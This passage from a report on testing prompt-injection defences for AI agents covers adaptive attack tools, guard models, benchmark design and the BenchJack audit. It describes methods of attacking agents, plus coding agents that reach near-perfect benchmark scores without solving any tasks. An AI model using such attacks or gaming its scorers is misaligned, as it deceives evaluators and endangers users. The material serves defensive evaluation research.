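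Unfinished tasks matter because an attacker may settle for disruption. PromptGuard, which discards whatever it flags, held one fixed attack to a success rate of 0.2%. But the agent finished only 16.2% of the users' tasks during that attack, about half as many as with no defence.

### PromptArmor and the strength of the test

Some defences have kept attack success rates low under adaptive testing. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to find and remove injected instructions in retrieved text before the agent reads it. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, the success rate of four standard attacks on AgentDojo fell from 54.5% to 0.0%. The filter wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean text and missed 0.13% of contaminated text.

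For the adaptive test, Shi and colleagues used an automated tool that generates attack templates and improves them according to how often they succeed. They ran it once against agents without a defence and once against agents protected by PromptArmor, and kept the five best templates from each run.

| | Templates developed without the defence | Templates developed against PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
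| Success rate, undefended agent | 70.48% | 36.99% |
| Success rate, agent with PromptArmor | 0.00% | 0.34% |
| Contaminated text that PromptArmor missed | 4.86% | 2.26% |

A rate of 0.34% is impressive, but the other figures suggest that the tool hardly adapted. If it had learned to evade PromptArmor, the templates in the right-hand column should have evaded it more often than those in the left-hand column. Instead, they did so less than half as often, and they were only about half as effective against an agent with no defence.

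PromptArmor may be so hard to evade that almost every attempt failed, which left the tool nothing to learn from. Or the tool may be poor at this kind of search, and a better attacker would get further. The test used only one tool and one model for the agent, with no human testers, so it can't show which explanation is right. I think it is good evidence that PromptArmor resists that tool, but weak evidence that it would resist a determined person.

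### Attackers with limited budgets

A defence may never face the strongest possible attacker. Searching for a weakness takes time and money, and it is worthwhile only if the attacker finds one before the developer does and can use it for long enough. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a game in which the defender first decides how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how hard to search.

The game concerns a single weakness. The attacker chooses an amount of effort a, and finds the weakness at a rate of ra, where r is how productive the effort is. The defender finds it at rate m. If the attacker gets there first, there is a break-in, which the defender ends at rate μ. The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the break-in lasts and pays c for each unit of effort. The expected profit is

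(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca

The condition for deterring the attacker follows in three steps.

1. The attacker wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m), and a break-in then lasts 1/μ on average.
2. Each extra unit of effort adds less to the chance of winning than the one before. If the first small amount of effort doesn't pay, no larger amount will.
3. At the start, effort brings in vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c. Searching is therefore not worthwhile when

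mμ ≥ vr/c

This condition depends on the product of the speeds of discovery and repair, so doubling either has the same deterrent effect. The two have different effects when the attacker isn't deterred, as an example with v = 4, r = 1 and c = 1 shows. In that example, the attacker gives up once mμ reaches 4.

| Discovery rate m | Repair rate μ | Chance of a break-in | Average time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
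| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 |

(The average time includes the occasions when no break-in happens.)

Deterring an attacker completely can cost more than leaving some risk of a break-in. Suppose a break-in costs the defender 8 per unit of time, raising the discovery rate by one costs 1.5, and raising the repair rate by one costs 2. Without new investment, the expected loss is 4. The cheapest way to deter the attacker completely costs 3.43. The best plan costs 3.03, including the remaining expected loss. Most of its spending goes to faster repair, and it leaves a one-in-three chance of a break-in.

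So a defence doesn't have to withstand every attack to be useful, and lengthening the attacker's search from 34 attempts to 51 may be enough in some cases. But Majumdar and Chavan chose their numbers for illustration, and the condition can easily fail for AI agents. If one attack works on everyone who uses a popular assistant, v is large. Automated attack tools make searching more productive and cheaper, which raises r and lowers c. The attackers in the study by He and colleagues broke half of PIGuard's cases with budgets one person could afford.

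The condition also doesn't include a benchmark score. To apply it, a developer would need to know how quickly the team finds new weaknesses and how long a break-in lasts before the team ends it.

### An adapting attacker inside the loop

Developers can raise the discovery rate by running an adapting attacker themselves, as OpenAI did when it adversarially trained its Atlas browser agent. OpenAI's attacker can test an injection in a simulator, which returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the injection several times before settling on it. It has an advantage over outside attackers because they don't see the agent's reasoning.

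In December 2025 OpenAI reported that this attacker had discovered a new class of attacks, including strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. In response, the company trained a new version of the agent and released it to all Atlas users. These are good reasons to think the loop finds real weaknesses. But OpenAI's account does not include the attack success rate for the agent before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much safer the new version was. The company also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

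A defence can also overfit to an internal attacker. If the attacker keeps using the same few approaches, as the two tools in Help Net Security's account did, the agent may become very good at resisting it but remain vulnerable to other attackers. Testing the new version against the attacker it trained with would not reveal this.

By July 2026 OpenAI had trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests of robustness, meaning they do so well that a better version could hardly score higher.

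A stronger attacker makes room for improvement again, but it also makes versions harder to compare. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed in 20% of cases in March, and attacks on a new version succeed in 20% in September against an improved attacker. The new version is probably more robust, even though the rate is the same. If the attacker had become weaker, perhaps because it had settled on one approach, the rate could have fallen without any improvement in the agent. Rerunning old attacks, as *RvB* did, partly avoids this problem. To compare versions on an adaptive test, the developer has to run both against the same attacker, with the same cases and number of attempts.

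iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports comparable figures from Gray Swan, an outside security company that tests many developers' models. Prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks in 2.3% of cases against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against its Gemini 4 Carbon and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance or to small details of the test. Neither report specifies whether Gray Swan revised its attacks in response to each model.

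The low figures depend heavily on the limit of 15 attacks. If every attack on Gemini 4 Argon had the same independent chance of success, a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks would mean about 0.16% per attack. An attacker with 250 attempts, roughly the largest budget in He and colleagues' tests, would then have a 32% chance of succeeding at least once. The true figure could be much lower if the successes all came from a few weak cases, or higher if the attacker learned from each failure.

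## How to run the loop so that its scores stay informative

Developers can set up the loop so that its results show more of the problems caused by gaps in the benchmark and by attackers adapting, although they can't eliminate either cause. Each safeguard has a drawback, usually that developers have to give up cases they could have learned from or write new ones.

### Repairing from one set of cases and testing on another

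Reading failed cases is the best way to find out what to repair, but once a developer has read a case, it is no longer good evidence of how the defence will handle unseen attacks. *BraveGuard* avoids this conflict by generating its own cases for each round of repairs and using outside benchmarks only at the end. Its guard models judge the full record of an AI agent's actions on a computer, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to theft.

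1. A search agent gathers research on attacks against AI agents and sorts it into kinds of harm and methods of attack. In the published version, 110 papers yielded 28 kinds of harm and 32 methods.
2. A generator turns these entries into tasks (7,308 in all). OpenClaw attempts the tasks while the system records every step.
3. A labelling component marks each complete run as safe or unsafe, and the guard model trains on the labelled runs.
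4. The guard judges a validation set of runs produced in the same way. Its errors determine which tasks the next round adds.

The outside benchmarks could influence this process only through the papers describing them, which could shape the list of threats.

The main outside test was *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,653 cases that each split a harmful goal into steps that look legitimate individually. On a subset of these cases, with GPT-5.5 running the agent, seven existing guard models averaged 38.79% accuracy, while three guards trained with the new method averaged 82.38%.

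The 38.79% is a low score to beat. Five of the seven existing guards caught fewer than one in seven of the unsafe runs, probably because their developers had built them to judge prompts and short conversations. The best of the seven, designed for full agent runs, scored 65.02%. The published figures imply that 195 of the 263 runs were unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 74.1%. The new guards caught 89% to 93% of the unsafe runs, but they also flagged 26 to 32 of the 68 safe ones. That false positive rate of 38% to 47%, which *BraveGuard* doesn't report, would be a serious problem in daily use.

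It is also unclear how much the repeated rounds contributed. One of the three guards had an accuracy of 26.24% before any training and 58.34% after training on tasks from a fixed list of threats. Extending the list through the literature search raised accuracy to 74.82%, and adding the repair rounds raised it to 83.65%, a gain of about nine points for all the rounds together. There are no scores for individual rounds, so a second or third round may have added nothing. There is also no comparison with the same amount of extra training data chosen without looking at the errors. The four accuracy figures may not all come from the same cases, because the other scores given for the two intermediate versions are incompatible with the 263 runs behind the first and last figures.

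The cases in the final test were new to the guards, but the test was not fully independent. The same researcher is first author of both papers, and both use categories such as "persistence establishment" and "compliance bypass". The test therefore rules out memorised cases better than it rules out fitting to categories or conventions. One guard was also tested on three benchmarks by other researchers, where it scored 86.4%, 67.4% and 57.8%. On the third, a general language model that flagged almost everything scored 53.7%.

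A held-out benchmark can also stop being held out once developers use its results. *BraveGuard* reports that its guard did worse than usual on data theft and compliance bypass in the AgentHazard test. If the developers focus on those categories next, the benchmark will have influenced the repairs, and they will need a different held-out benchmark to test the next version.

### Open, score-only and sealed cases

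A team with its own benchmark can apply the same principle by dividing the cases according to what developers may see. With 900 cases, the division might look like this.

| Part | Cases | What developers see | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 500 | Every case and every result | Finding gaps and writing repairs |
| Score-only | 200 | One total score per version | Choosing between versions |
| Sealed | 200 | Nothing until the release is final | Measuring the release once |

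The score-only part keeps developers from writing repairs around individual cases, but its scores become less reliable as the team uses them to choose between versions. Suppose a team tries ten versions that all have a true coverage of 90% and make independent errors. The best will score about 93% on the 200 cases by luck alone. If the team reports that score, it will announce an improvement that doesn't exist. Releasing the scores through a reusable holdout would slow this loss of reliability.

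The sealed part prevents this error, because nobody has used it to choose anything. Its weakness is its size. At 90% coverage, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200) ≈ 0.042

or about four percentage points either way. If half the cases are harmless, a false positive rate of 10% has a margin of about six points, since only 100 cases count towards it. Halving either margin would take four times as many cases.

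The team can compare two releases more precisely by running both on the same sealed cases. Suppose the old release handles 174 of the 200 correctly and the new one 180. Their results differ on 14 cases, and the new release is right on ten of those. The gain is three percentage points with a margin of error of about 3.6, so the new release may be no better than the old one. With a separate set of 200 cases for each release, the margin would have been about 6.2.

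After one use, the team retires the sealed cases and moves them to the open part, where developers can learn from them. The team does this even if the release does badly and they decide to repair it first, because testing the repaired version on the same cases would turn them into a second score-only set.

Replacing the cases takes a lot of work. If writing and checking one case takes two hours, the 200 new cases for each release take 400 hours. Four releases a year need 800 new cases, almost as many as the original benchmark. A team that can't do this much work could use the sealed set only for major releases. Reusing the same cases more often and still calling them sealed would be worse, because readers would trust the score too much.

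The team should keep each family of similar cases together in either the open or the sealed set. Otherwise, a rule that fits one attack template will pass on both sets. It also helps if someone outside the development team writes the sealed cases, so that they don't repeat the patterns of the open ones.

### A benchmark with private tasks

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division to test AI agents that find and repair security flaws in software. Each of its 250 tasks is a real open-source program with newly planted flaws. The agent receives a description of the program and the threats to it, but no hint of what the flaws are or where to find them. The researchers published 100 tasks and kept 150 private, and they will run an agent on the private tasks on request.

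The table shows the average success rate per attempt for five of the study's eleven agents, each named after the model that runs it.

| Model | 100 public tasks | 150 private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 64.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 52.0% | 44.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41.5% | 47.8% |

Gemini 4 Argon leads on the public tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Muse Wonder tie for first on the private ones. Across the eleven agents, the two scores differ by an average of 2.7 points. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the private ones, and chance alone can produce a difference of about ten points for a single agent. So there is no sign of overfitting, as one would expect before models could train on the public tasks. The comparison should become more useful over time. If a later model did 20 points better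 on the public tasks, its developers would have good reason to suspect it had trained on them.

Running the private tasks is cheap. The average cost of an attempt ranges from $0.04 to $3.87 depending on the agent, so four attempts at all 150 tasks would cost about $2,300 with the most expensive one. Replacing the tasks would presumably cost far more, since each needs planted flaws, working exploits, tests of the program's normal functions and a manual review. That may be why Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues plan to keep using the private tasks instead of retiring them. Each run also sends the tasks to the company whose model is being tested, so keeping them secret depends partly on that company not training on them.

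### Replacing old cases without losing comparability

Even secret test cases can become outdated. Abdelnabi and colleagues point out that researchers kept using intrusion detection data from the early 1990s for more than a decade, although it was obsolete within two years of release. They propose treating a security benchmark like a consumer price index. Maintainers would replace tasks as attacks and software change, just as statisticians update the index's basket of goods as people's spending changes.

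Replacing all the tasks would make it impossible to compare scores over time, so one suggestion is to combine a stable set of tasks with a changing one. The changing tasks could come from newly published vulnerabilities and current hacking competitions. In the example with 900 cases, the stable set might be 150 of the open cases.

Changing the tasks can make an improved defence look worse. Suppose version 1 of a filter scored 90% on last year's cases, and version 2 scores 86% on this year's. If version 1 scores 75% on this year's cases, version 2 is 11 points better on them. To make this comparison, the team has to keep version 1 working, which may be impossible if the filter relies on another company's language model and that company has withdrawn it.

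Developers will know the cases in the stable core well after a few releases, so a high score on it mainly shows that old repairs still work. The scores for the stable and changing cases should stay separate because an average could hide a decline in either.

Language models could write the new tasks, which would make renewing the benchmark less work. Abdelnabi and colleagues warn that this can become circular if the model that writes the tasks has the same blind spots as the system under test. They recommend using a variety of models and training data, which reduces the problem but can't eliminate it.

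They also recommend canary values, which are random strings that a benchmark's authors hide in its files. A canary has two uses.

- If a model can reproduce the string, it has almost certainly trained on a copy of the benchmark.
- If an agent outputs a string from a part of the test environment that it had no reason to read, it has gone somewhere it should not have been, and its score is not trustworthy.

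Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but their absence from a model's output is only weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on the test cases. Someone may have copied the test cases without the string, or reworded them. A guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" can't reproduce the string, so its developers would have to search the training data for it.

### Checking the scorer

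New or secret test cases help little if the scorer rewards the wrong thing. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest giving an AI agent a fixed budget, such as $10,000, to try to cheat on the benchmark. If the agent fails, the benchmark's developers can have some confidence that a high score reflects real ability.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) carried out an audit of this kind in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, using a tool called BenchJack. It directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its flaws and try to get the highest possible score without doing any of the tasks. The agent may use only information and actions available to an AI system taking the test. The team ran the tool on ten popular benchmarks of AI agents' skills, such as fixing software and using websites. BenchJack found 219 flaws and reached near-perfect scores on nine of the ten without solving any tasks.

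These benchmarks measure ability, not protection, but tests of defended agents often use similar simulated environments and automatic scoring, and may have similar flaws.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the benchmarks, and tested the repairs in two ways. The first was a static test, in which they retried the original method of cheating, and it failed almost everywhere. The second was an adaptive test, in which they ran BenchJack again on the repaired benchmarks. It found new methods, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. A team that ran only the static test would have concluded that the repairs had solved the problem.

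Further rounds helped where the basic design was sound. On four of the benchmarks, three rounds of repair and re-auditing reduced the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. Wang and colleagues chose these four because the first repair had worked well on them. The other benchmarks had design flaws that rewriting a few lines of code can't fix, such as running the agent and the scorer in the same process. Even the two benchmarks that reached zero may still have exploits that this auditor didn't find.

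A much easier check is to run an agent that does nothing. Any task on which it earns points has a faulty scorer. For a defence, the equivalent is to test one filter that blocks everything and another that lets everything through. Their scores provide a baseline. For example, a guard could have scored 74.1% on the AgentHazard runs by flagging them all.

Scorers can also be too strict. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of AI judges examine repaired programs, then reviewed by hand the cases where the judges disagreed with the automatic scorer. Some of the scorer's tests had rejected correct repairs because they differed from the expected one, while others had accepted incomplete repairs. The researchers corrected both kinds of error. After correcting a scorer, a team has to rescore earlier versions of the defence, or the change in the scorer will look like a change in the defence.

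### Estimating what nobody has found yet

All these tests measure how a defence handles known cases. A method from code-breaking estimates what remains undiscovered. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the German Enigma cipher. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied it to fuzzing, which tests a program by feeding it many automatically generated inputs. He compares a tester looking for new faults with an ecologist looking for new species in a rainforest.

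Suppose a team has collected 500 failures of a defence and sorted them into kinds. Twelve of the kinds contain just one failure each. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is

U ≈ f₁ / n = 12 / 500 = 2.4%

where n is the number of failures and f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

To see why this works, imagine reading the 500 failures in random order. The last one will be of a new kind only if no other failure shares its kind. That is true of 12 of the 500, so the chance is 12 in 500, or 2.4%. The next failure to arrive should have almost the same chance of being a new kind. With only 12 such kinds, the estimate is rough, and the true figure could easily be 1% or 4%.

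The estimate can also indicate how much risk would remain after repairs. If 5% of attacks currently succeed, and the team fully repairs every kind of failure it has seen, about 2.4% of those successful attacks should still succeed, which would lower the overall success rate to about 0.12%. This assumes that attackers keep sending the same mixture of attacks and that the repairs don't weaken the defence elsewhere.

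The 2.4% could consist of one moderately rare kind of failure or hundreds of very rare ones, so a low figure doesn't mean that few kinds remain. Böhme therefore also borrows ecologists' formulas for estimating how many species are still undiscovered. A common one takes the square of the number of kinds seen once and divides it by twice the number seen exactly twice. With 12 kinds seen once, if four had been seen twice, the estimate would be 12² / (2 × 4) = 18 undiscovered kinds. Ecologists regard the result as a minimum.

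*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that even if testing has found no failures, the estimate gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose one. The tester counts kinds of behaviour instead of kinds of failure. A failure would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. If 30 kinds of behaviour appeared exactly once in 10,000 tests, the limit would be about 0.3%.

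Böhme checked the method by fuzzing six security-critical programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging because the fuzzer adapts by building new inputs from earlier ones that revealed something new, which violates the method's assumption that each test is an independent draw from the same source.

But the estimate covers only what this fuzzer could eventually find. *Optimal discovery* likewise calculates a separate estimate for each source of discoveries. The shuffling argument requires the next failure to come from the same source as the other 500. If all 500 came from emails in English and an attacker starts writing in Portuguese, the estimate will still be 2.4%, even though the next failure may well be of a new kind. The same happens when attackers change their approach in response to a repair.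 An internal attacker that keeps repeating one approach also produces a reassuringly low estimate, because few of its failures are one of a kind.

The result also depends on how the team sorts the failures into kinds. If it treated every wording as a separate kind, all 500 might be unique and the estimate would be 100%. The team should therefore fix the sorting rules in advance and use them for every version.

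### What to report for each version

A single percentage leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge a new version. The following table is an example of the report a team might publish with a new version of the email filter. The figures are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 95% margins.

| What to report | New version | Previous version |
|---|---|---|
| What developers saw | All 500 open cases, ten scores from the score-only set, none of the sealed cases | Not applicable |
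| Old cases handled correctly (stable core) | 148 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| New harmful cases caught (sealed) | 90 of 100 (83–94%) | 84 of 100 |
| New harmless cases flagged (sealed) | 4 of 100 (2–10%) | 3 of 100 |
| Cases broken by an adapting attacker, with 250 attempts per case | 12 of 40 (18–45%) | 18 of 40 |
| Changes to the cases or the scorer | New sealed set, same scorer | Not applicable |

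Readers can use the entry on what developers saw to identify which figures are evidence about unseen attacks. The same figures would be much weaker evidence if the team had read the sealed cases.

Both versions faced the same sealed cases and the same attacker. The filter seems to have improved, but the adaptive test had only 40 cases, so a difference of six could be due to chance. The report should also describe the attacker, including the tools it used and how much of the filter's responses it could see.

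Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend running each test several times and reporting the worst result and the variation as well as the average. Doing so can change which system looks best. In tests by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average and succeeded on all four attempts at 132 of the 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the fourth-highest average but succeeded on all four attempts at 138 tasks, more than any other agent. An attacker who can try the same attack four times needs the defence to fail only once, so the share of attacks it stops every time may matter more than its average.
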